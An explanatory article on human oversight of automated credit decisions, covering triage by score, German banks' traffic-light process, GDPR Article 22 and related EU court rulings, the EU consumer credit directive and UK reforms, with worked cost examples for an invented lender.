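# Risk-proportionate oversight of automated credit approvals

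## How a credit application is decided and where people can check it

In automated credit approval, a computer grants loans using rules and statistical estimates that the lender fixed in advance, and no member of staff considers the individual application. Many lenders let the computer approve the safest applications and refuse the riskiest, send the rest to staff, and have auditors review some of the results afterwards. Risk-proportionate oversight is the principle that checks on these decisions should become more intensive as a wrong decision becomes more likely, more harmful and harder to undo.

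### From application form to decision

Someone applying for a personal loan, which is a loan not secured by a house or car, starts by filling in a form with their income, expenses, employment, address and the amount they want to borrow. The lender adds any information it already has, such as the history of the applicant's current account, and buys a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of debts and missed payments from many lenders.

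The lender then runs identity and fraud checks to confirm that the applicant exists and is the person applying, and to look for signs of forged documents or a stolen identity. These checks don't assess whether the applicant will repay, but every later step depends on them, because even an excellent repayment history is worthless as evidence if it belongs to somebody else.

The lender then applies its policy rules, which are fixed conditions that approve, refuse or refer an application without estimating risk. Fair4All Finance's *Good Practice Lending Guide RM04 Credit Risk Lending Policy* (2024), written for small British lenders and credit unions, sorts them into three kinds. A decline rule refuses an application outright, for example if the applicant is bankrupt. A referral rule sends it to an experienced assessor. An auto-accept rule approves it, usually only when no other rule applies.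 Decline rules take precedence over referral rules, and referral rules over auto-accept rules. Staff rarely override a decline rule, and under the guide only a senior person such as the head of credit may do so.

A credit score is a number that expresses a statistical model's estimate of an applicant's chance of default, that is, of failing to repay as agreed. The simplest models assign points for things like length of employment, time at the current address and income, and add them up. The best-known American scores, from FICO, run in their classic form from 300 to 850 and rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind within 24 months. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the American bank supervisor's examination manual whose text dates from 2007, warns that scores simplify a complicated reality and at best approximate risk. It also leaves each bank to set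 its own cut-offs according to how much risk it wants to carry. Cut-offs are the scores or default probabilities at which a bank changes how it treats an application.

A hypothetical lender makes this concrete. It receives 10,000 applications a month and, leaving policy rules aside, sorts them by estimated default risk:

| Estimated default risk | Applications a month | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6,000 | Automated approval |
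| 10% to 25% | 1,500 | Referral to a member of staff |
| Above 25% | 2,500 | Automated refusal |

This example uses an invented lender and invented figures, chosen for easy arithmetic. The lender earns €400 on a loan that the borrower repays, loses €3,000 on a default and pays €30 for each human review. Sorting applications in this way is called triage, and the range from 10% to 25% is the lender's referral band. A real lender would work out the limits of its band from its own margins, losses and review costs.

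A credit score estimates an applicant's risk but doesn't recommend a decision. If the estimate is 8%, a lender with a cut-off of 10% would approve her, while a more cautious lender with a cut-off of 5% would refuse her. If she is 17 and both lenders have a minimum age of 18, that policy rule would exclude her whatever her score. An applicant who complains about "the algorithm" may therefore be objecting to the data, the model, a rule or management's choice of cut-off, and each needs a different fix.

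The last step is to notify the applicant. Successful applicants receive a contract stating the amount and interest rate, and the others receive a refusal, which may or may not include a usable reason.

### The traffic-light process in German banks

Few published accounts describe how lenders combine these parts, because banks disclose little about it. One of the more detailed is *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), from Berlin's Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG). It is based on 13 interviews with 19 experts about German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. Ten worked for lenders. The others included debt advisers, researchers, and representatives of the financial supervisor BaFin and of Schufa, the dominant German credit bureau.

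In the process the interviewees describe, the bank calculates an internal rating from its own data, such as income, spending and account history, and obtains an external score, usually from Schufa. The bank's system combines the two under rules that management has set and shows the front-desk adviser a recommendation as a traffic light. Green means approve and red means refuse. Yellow means the system reached no clear recommendation, and the adviser passes the case to a risk analyst. The interviewees said the system uses if-then rules without machine learning, though several staff who used it every day believed it was AI.

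In *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe*, a longer practice report in German, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) found that front-desk staff have in effect no discretion when the light is green or red. Staff can look up the score and the underlying data, which the screen does not show by default, but they seldom do. When the light is yellow, they may add their own recommendation, which does not bind the analyst. A green-light loan is therefore close to an automated approval, even when the customer is sitting opposite an employee.

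Risk analysts, by contrast, see the rating and everything else the bank holds on the applicant, and they can depart from the rating in either direction. Interviewees said that an analyst typically decides one or two cases a day. This slow pace probably reflects the size of the loans, since the study includes mortgages. Few banks could afford half a day's work on a used-car loan.

Some of the most instructive cases never get a yellow light. A bank adviser told the researchers about a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap. "From the machine's point of view, he currently has no income," the adviser said, and the system would always refuse him unless there was another way to enter the facts. In another case, parents on parental leave got a home loan after a colleague agreed to process everything by hand. The form could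 not record either situation. The system can rate such an application as clearly bad when it is only unusual, so a procedure that refers only doubtful scores to staff will miss it. In the German banks, a red light is reviewed only if the front desk spots an exception or the customer expressly asks for a review.

Staff also used their discretion to refuse credit. The same adviser described colleagues in the credit department who turned down a sound customer because the bank had once had a default in that customer's industry. A researcher recalled a bank representative saying at a conference that his bank would refuse a consumer loan if an employee had a bad gut feeling, even when the figures looked good.

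This evidence comes from interviews with a small group, and Züger and colleagues caution that practice elsewhere in the industry may differ. It shows how the process is meant to run and what the people inside it believe about it. It includes no figures on how many red lights staff reversed or how those loans turned out.

### Before the decision, on appeal and in an audit

A person can act on a credit decision at three points, and each brings a different set of applications into view.

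Before the lender decides, staff review the applications that triage refers to them. Fair4All Finance gives two main reasons for referral: the applicant falls just above or below the threshold, or information is missing, for instance because the credit bureau could not supply a report. The FDIC describes another source of doubt at lenders that use two scores at once, where an applicant passes one cut-off and fails the other. Some lenders mark referred cases as probable refusals or probable acceptances, and the assessor looks for grounds to decide otherwise. A review at this stage can prevent a mistake before it hurts anyone, but it adds delay and wage costs to every referred case, including those where the reviewer agrees with the score.

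Applicants choose which decisions are reviewed on appeal, when they ask the lender or an outside body to look again at a refusal or at the terms of an offer. They may contest decisions that were clear-cut for the system, as the man with the severance payment had every reason to do. In May 2024, Fair4All Finance interpreted the data protection rules then in force in Britain as requiring a separate manual process for anyone who challenges an automated decision. This process had to be independent of the original one and more than a formality. Under that interpretation, even a lender that automates all its initial decisions has to keep some underwriters, the staff who assess loans by hand.

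An appeal helps only applicants who file one, and filing one is harder without knowing the reason for the refusal. Züger and colleagues found that German lenders vary a good deal in how precisely they explain a refusal, and that some explain it only on request. One of their interviewees, Duygu Damar-Blanken of the Institute for Financial Services in Hamburg, wants banks to give at least the main grounds, such as an income too low for the sum requested. Applicants who do not know that the bank has the wrong income on file can hardly correct it.

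An audit comes last, when people who did not make the decisions check a set of them or the system that produced them. In the German case, the bank's own audit department examines staffing, legal compliance and new products or processes, while outside auditors, BaFin and the European Central Bank conduct external audits. The audit is the only one of the three points that routinely covers automated approvals, since triage keeps those away from staff and a borrower who has just received the money has little reason to appeal. An auditor who finds a faulty rule can protect every later applicant from it, but the discovery may come months too late for the people it has already turned away.

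### Wrongful refusals, defaults and process errors

A lending decision can turn out badly in two ways. The lender can refuse someone who would have repaid, or it can lend to someone who defaults.

A wrong decision can harm both the lender and the applicant. When the hypothetical lender turns away a good customer, it forgoes €400, while the applicant may lose the car needed for a job or pay more to borrow elsewhere. The lender's accounts do not show the applicant's losses. When the lender approves a borrower who defaults, it loses €3,000, which equals the profit on seven and a half good loans. Approval does not always benefit the applicant, because a borrower who defaults faces arrears, debt collection and a damaged credit record. Debt advisers in the German study complained that loans were granted too readily, based on declarations of income and spending that one adviser thought so flattering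 as to be fictitious.

Defaults are also easier to see than wrongful refusals. A default appears in the lender's books within months or years, but a wrongful refusal leaves no record, because lenders can observe repayment only on loans they made. This gap in the evidence is known as selective labels. Züger and colleagues point out that if a bank's rules class some combination of characteristics as too risky from the outset, the bank will never accumulate the repayment records that could correct those rules. Refused applicants may feel certain that they would have paid, but they cannot prove it either. A lender that learns only from the errors it can see will tend to become stricter, and its default figures will seem to confirm that it was right.

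A default does not by itself show that the approval was a mistake. Fair4All Finance gives the example of a customer who can easily afford the loan when applying but unexpectedly loses their job a few months later. No reviewer could have found that in the file. The same applies to groups of borrowers. Suppose the hypothetical lender approves 100 people with an estimated default risk of 8%, and the estimate is exactly right. Ninety-two repay and bring in €36,800, eight default and cost €24,000, and the lender gains €12,800. The lender was right, on its own terms, to approve all 100. It could not have approved only the 92, because the information available did not distinguish them from the eight. But if 15 in every 100 such borrowers defaulted across a large number of loans, that would show the estimate was wrong.

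Repayment does not prove that a lending decision was sound. Fair4All Finance distinguishes credit risk, the risk that the lender will lose money, from affordability, the borrower's ability to repay without getting into difficulty. For example, a customer who runs up credit card debt to meet every instalment is a good credit risk but could not afford the loan.

Judging the decision itself requires a different concept, the process error, which is a decision made on wrong data or against the lender's own rules, whether or not the borrower later repays. Applicants mistype figures or put them in the wrong field. Credit bureau entries go out of date, and a lawyer interviewed by the HIIG team said that certain companies supplying data to Schufa had repeatedly produced faulty entries. Missing data can also cause errors. The FDIC manual describes lenders that did not report a customer's credit limit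 to the bureau. The scoring model might then substitute the customer's highest past balance, which made the card look closer to its limit than it was and lowered the customer's score even though they had done nothing wrong.

The evidence of a process error is in the file. A reviewer can compare the recorded income with the payslip, or the rule with its application, on the day of the decision, for refusals as well as approvals. A refusal counts as wrongful if it rested on such an error or if the applicant would have repaid. Careful staff can find the error, but they cannot tell from a single case whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

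### The dispute over human attention

Human review is expensive enough that a lender can afford either many quick reviews or a few thorough ones. The hypothetical lender spends €45,000 a month on its 1,500 referrals, or €30 each. Reviewing the 2,500 automated refusals as well would add €75,000, and reviewing all 10,000 applications would cost €300,000. These figures assume quick reviews. At the German analysts' pace of two cases a day, the 1,500 referrals alone would occupy about 38 people working 20 days a month, and €30 would cover only a small part of the half day each case takes.

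People who accept all of this still disagree about how staff should spend their time. Some think a refusal is serious enough for the applicant that a person should take responsibility for every one, however clear the score. Others would let the computer approve or refuse clear cases and have staff concentrate on applications that are doubtful or that the applicant contests. A third group thinks case-by-case review is a poor use of staff and would have them test the rules, the model and the results across thousands of loans. Firms may already be moving towards this third approach. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, expects staff to move from working close to each decision towards monitoring outcomes and intervening when a system exceeds its agreed limits.

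Reviewing refused applicants' files, examining doubtful cases and carrying out the audit all draw on the same limited hours of human attention. Where should those hours go?

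## The case for a human decision whenever credit is refused

One view is that a lender may let a computer approve credit applications, but only a person may refuse one, and that person must have considered the application and been free to approve it.

Much of the argument rests on the harm a refusal can do to the applicant, who may be unable to buy a car she needs for work. A bad credit record also affects more than loans. Mattassoglio (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Credit Scoring*, notes that Schufa has over 9,000 business partners in Germany, including phone companies and electricity suppliers, and that its scores also affect people looking for a flat. Applying to another lender may not help if that lender buys the same score.

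Lenders that use credit scores also judge applicants by how similar people have behaved. According to a 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, reprinted with Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* (2024), Schufa assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. If 40 of 100 applicants whom the hypothetical lender refuses automatically would default, approving all 100 would lose the lender €96,000, so refusing them makes business sense. But the other 60 go without a loan they would have repaid, because of how others like them behaved.

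This argument supports a human decision only if the person can find out something that the score left out. An experienced underwriter also judges applicants by comparing them with earlier borrowers, and can't tell the 60 from the 40 by studying the same file for longer.

A person can sometimes clear up a case by asking the applicant about it. One conversation would have been enough for the German bank customer with the severance payment. Kisby, in *Look before you leap*, makes a similar point about erratic spending, which an underwriter might ask about but a model might treat as grounds to decline. Kisby is the chief compliance officer of Lenvi, a British firm that sells lending software, so the point is unlikely to come from a dislike of automation.

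The remaining argument is about responsibility. British rules already make named senior managers answerable for their part of a firm, and Kisby observes that they can't delegate this responsibility to an algorithm. But a manager who approved a cut-off two years ago has never heard of the applicant. Supporters of human refusals want someone closer to her, who can say why her application failed and would be embarrassed to give a bad reason.

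Requiring a human to decide on refusals makes sense only where that person could lawfully approve the credit. If a 17-year-old applies to a lender that is legally allowed to lend only to adults, a reviewer can only check the date of birth.

### Why approvals get easier treatment

People who hold this view usually accept automated approvals. At first sight, the reason is that a successful applicant got what she asked for and can still decline the offer.

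The lender's incentives are a better reason to have a person review refusals. A default costs the hypothetical lender seven and a half times as much as turning away a good customer, so it already has a strong reason to guard against bad approvals. Its books also show only the defaults, not the good customers it refused. If human review should go where the lender's self-interest protects applicants least, refusals need it more than approvals do.

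That reasoning fails for some kinds of credit. Suppose another lender charges much more and earns €1,500 on each loan that is repaid, while still losing €3,000 on each default. If 30 of its 100 borrowers default, it makes €105,000 on the other 70, loses €90,000 and comes out €15,000 ahead. This lender has no financial reason to stop approving such borrowers, even though nearly a third default. A lender also has little financial reason to refuse a loan that the borrower can't afford but repays on time.

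An unaffordable loan can be harder to undo than a refusal. Someone who defaults on a loan secured on her home can lose the home, while someone refused a holiday loan only misses a holiday. Requiring a human decision for refusals but not approvals is reasonable for cheap, modest credit from a lender that loses money when its borrowers struggle to repay. It is a poor general rule, and those who want people to decide refusals should also want people to review approvals of expensive credit.

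### Article 22 of the GDPR

European law starts from a rule close to this view but partly departs from it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice reads this right as a prohibition in principle, so it binds the lender even if the applicant never invokes it.

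The Article applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects on the person or affect her "similarly significantly". The regulation doesn't define that phrase, but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Article doesn't distinguish between refusals and approvals. An automated approval that leads to a loan contract arguably has legal effects too, so the distinction comes from the view's supporters.

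Lenders have relied on the word "solely" in Article 22. According to Noguera, companies generally believed before 2023 that they could avoid the article by having an employee take the last step, even if the employee relied heavily on the score.

The prohibition has three exceptions. A lender may decide by computer alone if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant;
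- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the applicant has explicitly consented.

A lender that relies on the contract or on consent to justify an automated decision must give the applicant at least the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The Court expects national laws that authorise automated decisions to include the same rights. The lender may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, in the decision only under narrower conditions.

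Article 22's safeguards allow a computer to refuse credit and require the lender to provide a human review afterwards if the applicant asks for one. An applicant who gives up after the first letter may never reach a person. The safeguards therefore leave rejected applicants to start the review themselves, which supporters of human refusals want to avoid.

### When the score is the decision

The Schufa case began when a bank refused a loan to a German woman, known in the proceedings as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from Schufa. She asked the company for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which factors it had used and how much each counted. It added that its business partners, not Schufa, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in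 the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

According to Noguera, a bank employee had made the final decision. The Wiesbaden court had nevertheless found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's application in almost all cases. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that in these circumstances Schufa's calculation was itself an automated decision under Article 22. The test is whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, continue or end a contract.

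The Court was worried that dividing the work between Schufa and the bank could leave the applicant with no one both obliged and able to explain the calculation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Schufa would not owe OQ an explanation, because it had decided nothing. The bank generally doesn't have the information to give one.

The ruling still allows credit scores of this kind, but only under one of the three exceptions and with the safeguards that go with it. The Court left it to the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether Germany's law on scoring provides a valid exception. Those judges had serious doubts, because the law regulates how scores are used but not how they are calculated.

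The Court also set no threshold for "draws strongly". A lender that refuses almost all applicants with low scores meets the test, but it is unclear whether one that overrides one low score in five does. The test is also harder to apply to banks like those that Züger and colleagues studied, which combine a Schufa score with their own internal rating. The more weight the internal rating carries, the harder it is to say that the Schufa score determined the result. The Court didn't rule on ratings that a bank produces for itself. The gap in explanations is smaller for these ratings because the bank holds the information, and the dispute would be over whether an adviser who passes on a red light is taking part in the decision at all.

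The judgment is a partial victory for those who want a person to decide every refusal. It removes the easiest way to pass off an automated refusal as an employee's decision, but it doesn't require a person to consider each refusal.

### What the applicant is entitled to know

The Court took up the applicant's right to an explanation in a second case, C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The company challenged the order, lost and then complied only in part. Mattassoglio reports that, according to the applicant, the explanation implied she was a particularly good risk, although the check had found the opposite.

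*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer-law blog, explains that under the Court's ruling of 27 February 2025, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. The applicant must be able to see which of her data the company used and how far different data would have changed the result. A formula or a description of every computational step is not enough, because she could not make use of either.

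A proper explanation would tell the man with the severance payment that the bank had recorded no income and that a sufficient income would have changed the decision. He would then know what to dispute. Most refused applicants could do less with such an explanation, because their low income was recorded accurately and they would have nothing to correct.

Companies can still invoke trade secrets, but they must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. This is slow. OQ complained in October 2018, and the Court ruled on her case more than five years later, when few people would still want the loan.

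### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the plan as a move away from the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the Article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

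The presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, then circulated an explanatory note in April 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). At the request of several delegations, the presidency's compromise kept the prohibition and the limited exceptions. But it also added a clarification to the preamble that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could have been made another way.

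The clarification could matter a great deal to lenders. Almost any lender could pay staff to decide, so few could rely on the contract exception if "necessary" were read strictly. With the clarification, having underwriters available would no longer prevent a lender from using the exception. The prohibition would remain, but the exception most useful to lenders would become easier to use.

The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, in The Brussels Times, describes several changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22. It also reports that talks will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Until a new law takes effect, Article 22 continues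 to apply as the Court has interpreted it.

### Cost at volume

The obvious objection to having people decide refusals is the cost. At €30 each, the hypothetical lender's 2,500 refusals a month would cost €75,000 to review. If the applicants whom reviewers approve default at a rate of 8%, each of their loans earns €128 on average. The lender would then have to reverse 586 refusals a month, almost one in four, to recover the money. It is hard to believe that so many of its clearest refusals are mistakes of that kind.

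Supporters can reply that the review is meant to protect applicants, not to pay for itself. Spread over the 6,000 automated approvals, it costs €12.50 a loan. Many borrowers might pay that for a guarantee that a person would look at their application before the lender refused it.

The reply works for quick reviews, but at the German analysts' pace of two cases a day, the 2,500 refusals would need about 63 people. If half a day's work costs €150, the bill rises to €375,000, or €62.50 per approved loan. Some borrowers near the cut-off would then no longer be worth lending to, so a rule meant to protect people from refusal would lead to more refusals. Reviews are even harder to justify for small contracts, because €30 is three months' payments on the Austrian woman's phone contract, although her case shows that small contracts can go wrong too.

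Requiring a human decision for only some refusals would cost less. Kisby wants Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to set clear rules on when a person must review refusals, reductions in credit limits and action over debts, especially where a customer shows signs of vulnerability. But this approach gives up the claim that every refusal needs a person, and somebody has to detect the vulnerability before the lender has spoken to the customer.

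### Review in name only

The more damaging objection is that a lender can satisfy the rule without any real change. It can give an employee a list of refusals, allow her 30 seconds for each and record 2,500 human decisions. German front-desk staff already do something similar when they relay a red light.

Such a review could leave applicants worse off. Article 22 gives the right to human intervention only to people who have received a solely automated decision. If the employee's click turns the refusal into a human decision, the applicant may lose that right, along with the right to an explanation that the Austrian woman relied on. The Schufa judgment prevents this when an outside score plays the determining role, but the law is less clear when the bank produces the rating itself.

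Supporters answer that this is an argument for enforcing the rule properly. They are right that a bad version of a safeguard doesn't discredit every version, but it is difficult to tell a good version from a bad one. If a reviewer confirms 98% of refusals, she may not be paying attention, or the score may nearly always have been right in the cases she saw. To tell which, a supervisor would have to know what she looked at, whether she contacted anyone and what happened when she disagreed.

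### What reviewers would have to be able to do

The case for a human decision on every refusal holds only if reviewers can learn things the score didn't take into account. They need to be able to phone the applicant or ask for a document, because rereading the same file mostly gives the same answer. They also need the time to do this and the authority to approve the loan without fearing for their bonus if it later goes bad.

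Reviewers must then choose well. The hypothetical lender gains €400 if a loan is repaid and loses €3,000 if it isn't, so it breaks even when the risk of default is just under 12%. If 40% of the refused applicants would default, a reviewer has to find a group among them whose risk is less than a third of the average. If she can't, her reversals lose money and put some of the people she meant to help into debt. She also has to be even-handed. A reviewer who sees only refusals can't refuse anyone else, but she can favour applicants who remind her of herself when she decides which refusals to reverse.

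Correcting process errors is much easier for a reviewer, who can fix a mistyped salary and run the score again without having to predict better than the model does. The case for human refusals is therefore strongest where wrong or missing data cause many of the refusals, and much weaker where the data are right and the applicant is a poor risk. It also depends on how well reviewers perform in practice, because if the rule works only with excellent underwriters, a single medium-sized lender would need several dozen of them.

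## The case for automating clear cases and reviewing doubtful and contested ones

A lender that can hire only a few excellent underwriters can assign them the applications where they are most likely to change the result. Under this design, a computer settles the clear cases, staff decide the doubtful ones, and any refused applicant can ask for a person to review the decision. Auditors check a sample of all decisions, including approvals that no staff member has seen.

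Advocates of this approach argue that a review is more likely to change the decision in a doubtful case than in a clear one. If the hypothetical lender approves an applicant with a default risk of 3%, it earns €298 on average. At 12% it loses €8, and at 40% it loses €960. A phone call that moves the risk estimate by two or three percentage points can change the decision on the applicant at 12%, but not on the other two.

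That calculation uses only what the lender knows. The applicant at 40% may know that her file is wrong, and an appeal lets her say so. Someone with a payslip that contradicts the refusal has good reason to appeal, so advocates expect more mistakes among appealed refusals than among refusals picked at random.

### The design step by step

The table sets out one version of the design for the hypothetical lender.

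| Step | Who acts | What the lender records | What triggers escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Policy rules | The computer, under the head of credit's rules | The rule, its version and the data that triggered it | Missing or contradictory data: to an underwriter |
| 2. Automated approval or refusal | The computer, below 10% or above 25% estimated risk | The score, model version, cut-off and terms | A fraud warning or an unusually large loan: to an underwriter |
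| 3. Referral | An underwriter | Her evidence, her decision and her reason for any override | A loan above her limit: to a senior underwriter |
| 4. Notice with reasons | The computer, using wording that staff have checked | The reasons and data in the notice, and its date | A dispute from the applicant: to appeal |
| 5. Appeal | A second underwriter, with authority to approve | The applicant's evidence, the reviewer's checks, the result and the reason for it | An error that may affect other applicants: to the head of credit |
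| 6. Audit sample | Auditors who made none of the decisions | The files in the sample and the errors in them | A serious or repeated error: to a senior manager who can suspend the rule |
| 7. Rule change | The head of credit | The old rule, the new rule, the reason and the test results | Past refusals under a faulty rule: back to underwriters |

Suppose a nurse applies for a loan and types her monthly income as €290 instead of €2,900. The lender has a policy rule that excludes anyone with an income below €1,000, so the computer refuses her without calculating a score. The notice gives the income on file and the minimum, so she spots the mistake and sends a payslip. An underwriter corrects the figure and reruns the application. The estimated risk is 6%, and the lender approves the loan.

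After correcting this one refusal, the lender takes a last step to help applicants who made the same mistake and gave up. The underwriter records the cause as a wrong income figure. If the head of credit finds 20 such entries in a month, she can add a prompt to the form to check any full-time salary below €500. She can also search the past year's refusals for implausible incomes and invite those people to apply again.

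This works only if staff record specific reasons for their overrides. The head of credit can't use a note that says "manual approval", but "returns to full pay in March, employer's letter seen" could support a new rule.

Changing rules because of overrides takes more caution than correcting a form. Suppose underwriters approve 40 referred applicants on parental leave because their incomes will soon recover, and 37 of them repay. Those repayments aren't enough to justify approving all such applicants automatically, because the underwriters chose the 40 from a larger group, perhaps because they had savings or a firm date for going back to work, and the others might default more often. A safer first change would be to send every applicant on parental leave to an underwriter, including those the computer would have refused.

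### When the score is clear but the case is not

The design is weakest when an applicant's circumstances are unusual but her score is not in doubt. The German bank customer with the severance payment, for instance, would never have reached step three.

Advocates have two partial answers. The lender can write referral rules for circumstances that its form handles badly, such as a recent lump sum or a period of leave. It can also add a box for anything the form doesn't cover, and have a person read the entry before the computer refuses the application. If a fifth of the 2,500 applicants facing automated refusal each month used the box, reading their applications at €30 each would cost €15,000 a month.

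Neither answer helps applicants whose circumstances nobody foresaw and who didn't think to mention them. For these applicants, the design relies on the appeal, so it also relies on a notice clear enough to show them what went wrong.

### Sorting by doubt and sorting by stakes

The referral band sorts applications by how doubtful they are, whereas Mills, in his review for the Financial Conduct Authority, sorts tasks mainly by what is at stake. He expects retail finance firms to adopt a risk-tiered model, with more automation for routine, easily reversed tasks and stronger controls for actions that involve a lot of money or greatly affect the customer. A firm can have a person approve an action in advance, supervise the process while it runs, or review only the exceptions.

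Sorting loans by doubt and sorting them by stakes can give opposite results. A €500 loan at 12% risk is doubtful, but the stakes are low. A €60,000 loan at 3% risk is a clear case, but if it is secured on the borrower's home, she could lose her home if the decision is wrong. A referral band based on the score alone sends the small loan to a person and lets the computer approve the large one. A lender that took stakes seriously would add a policy rule referring large or secured loans to staff whatever the score, and might let the computer decide more of the small ones.

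Mills also describes five levels of autonomy for AI systems, each named after the role left to the person:

- **Operator:** the person uses AI as a tool, for example to summarise a customer's file.
- **Collaborator:** the person and the AI system work through a task together.
- **Consultant:** the AI system makes a recommendation and the person decides.
- **Approver:** the AI system prepares an action and the person authorises it.
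- **Observer:** the AI system acts within agreed limits and the person monitors the results.

Mills's lending example is at the consultant level. An AI system recommends decisions on loans to small businesses and specialist borrowers, and underwriters guide the unusual cases. The hypothetical lender's referrals would also fit this level, since the underwriter sees a score but makes the decision herself.

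Mills separates autonomy from automation, so automated approvals do not necessarily belong at the observer level, even if they look like they do. If a lender adds a machine learning model to a loan assessment that already ran without staff, the level of autonomy changes little because the human role stays the same. An old-fashioned scorecard can decide thousands of applications without having any autonomy in this sense. The scale is more useful for identifying what staff still do than for judging how risky a credit process is.

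Even then, a job title is little evidence that someone exercises judgment. A German front-desk adviser who passes on a green light is an approver only on paper. Mills himself argues that it won't be enough for a firm to say that a person remains in the loop. The firm has to settle what that person should do, what information she gets, when she can intervene, how she records a challenge and how she escalates a case. He warns that oversight can weaken when reviewers are overworked, lack the right information or rely too readily on the system's output.

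The risk-tiered model is a forecast of how firms will organise themselves, based on submissions and meetings with the industry and others. It does not test whether tiers reduce wrong decisions.

### Why the design needs a legal right to review

The hypothetical lender already spends €45,000 a month on referrals. Suppose that 5% of the 2,500 applicants refused by the computer make an appeal, and that each appeal takes half a day's work, which costs €150. That adds €18,750. Auditing 100 files just as thoroughly adds €15,000, which brings the total to €78,750.

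A quick €30 review of every referral and every automated refusal would cost €120,000, and that would not cover any thorough appeals or an audit. The combined design costs less and spends five times as much on each contested case.

The saving depends on most refused applicants not appealing, and disappears once 400 of the 2,500 (16%) appeal. The lender therefore has a financial reason to keep its notices vague and its appeal form hard to find. Doing so would also make its decisions look less disputed than they are and deprive the head of credit of the evidence she needs to improve the rules.

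Advocates of the design can't rely on lenders to resist that temptation, so they need a law that entitles applicants to a usable notice and a real review. The European Union, the UK and Colorado have each created a right to review on request, but they differ over which decisions it covers and when a lender can refuse a review.

### The EU's consumer credit directive

*Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) on consumer credit gives applicants a right to human review that is separate from Article 22 of the GDPR. Member states have had to apply the national laws that implement it since 20 November 2026. Article 18 of the directive governs creditworthiness assessments, in which a lender judges whether a consumer is likely to meet her obligations.

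Article 18(6) limits what an appeal can achieve, because it allows a lender to grant the credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed. A reviewer who feels sorry for an applicant still has to find something that changes the assessment, such as the nurse's payslip, before approving her.

Under Article 18(7), once a lender has concluded the agreement, it can't cancel the loan, or change it to the borrower's disadvantage, on the grounds that it carried out the assessment incorrectly. The exception is when the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. If the nurse had accidentally typed €29,000 and the lender had approved too large a loan, the lender could use this exception only with proof that she knew the figure was false.

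A mistaken approval is harder for the lender to undo than a mistaken refusal. The lender can offer a loan to someone it refused last week, but it can't cancel a signed loan just because its own software misread a bank statement. If irreversible actions deserve stronger controls, as Mills suggests, that is an argument for checking some approvals before the contract is signed. A later audit can prevent further bad loans, but the lender can't withdraw the ones it has already made. It may still change their terms in the borrower's favour, for instance by reducing the interest.

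Article 18(8) gives applicants the right to human intervention whenever the assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on such processing. Applicants therefore keep the Article 18(8) right even if an employee clicks through a list of refusals. An applicant whose case went to a German risk analyst also has it if an automated rating formed part of the assessment.

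The applicant can ask the lender for three things:

- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- a chance to put her own point of view; and
- a review of both the assessment and the decision on the credit.

The wording doesn't limit these rights to people the lender has refused. A borrower who thinks the lender has overestimated what she can afford could also ask for a review, although by then she may already have signed.

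Under Article 18(9), the lender must inform the applicant of a refusal without delay and, where relevant, refer her to debt advice. If the assessment was based on automated processing, the lender must also tell her so, and explain her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. But she gets the full explanation under Article 18(8) only if she asks for it. The nurse might therefore receive a notice that doesn't mention the €290 and have to request the explanation to discover her mistake.

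The article comes close to steps four and five of the combined design, but it sets no deadline for the review. It also does not require the reviewer to be independent of the person who made the first decision, or specify what evidence the reviewer must examine. Unless national law or the courts prevent it, an applicant could wait months and then have her case reviewed by the employee who refused her.

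The right has one advantage over Article 22 of the GDPR. Because it is part of consumer credit law, it would remain if the EU made Article 22 easier for lenders to satisfy.

### Articles 22A to 22D in the UK

UK law now permits automated decisions by default. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles.

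Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Article 22B restricts significant automated decisions that use special category data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Decisions that use only other personal data, such as the income and repayment records behind most credit decisions, no longer fall under a general prohibition.

Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the lender must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention and let them contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers add detail through regulations.

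In theory, this fits the combined design well. A lender may automate clear cases without needing an exception to justify it, and must make a person available to applicants who dispute the result.

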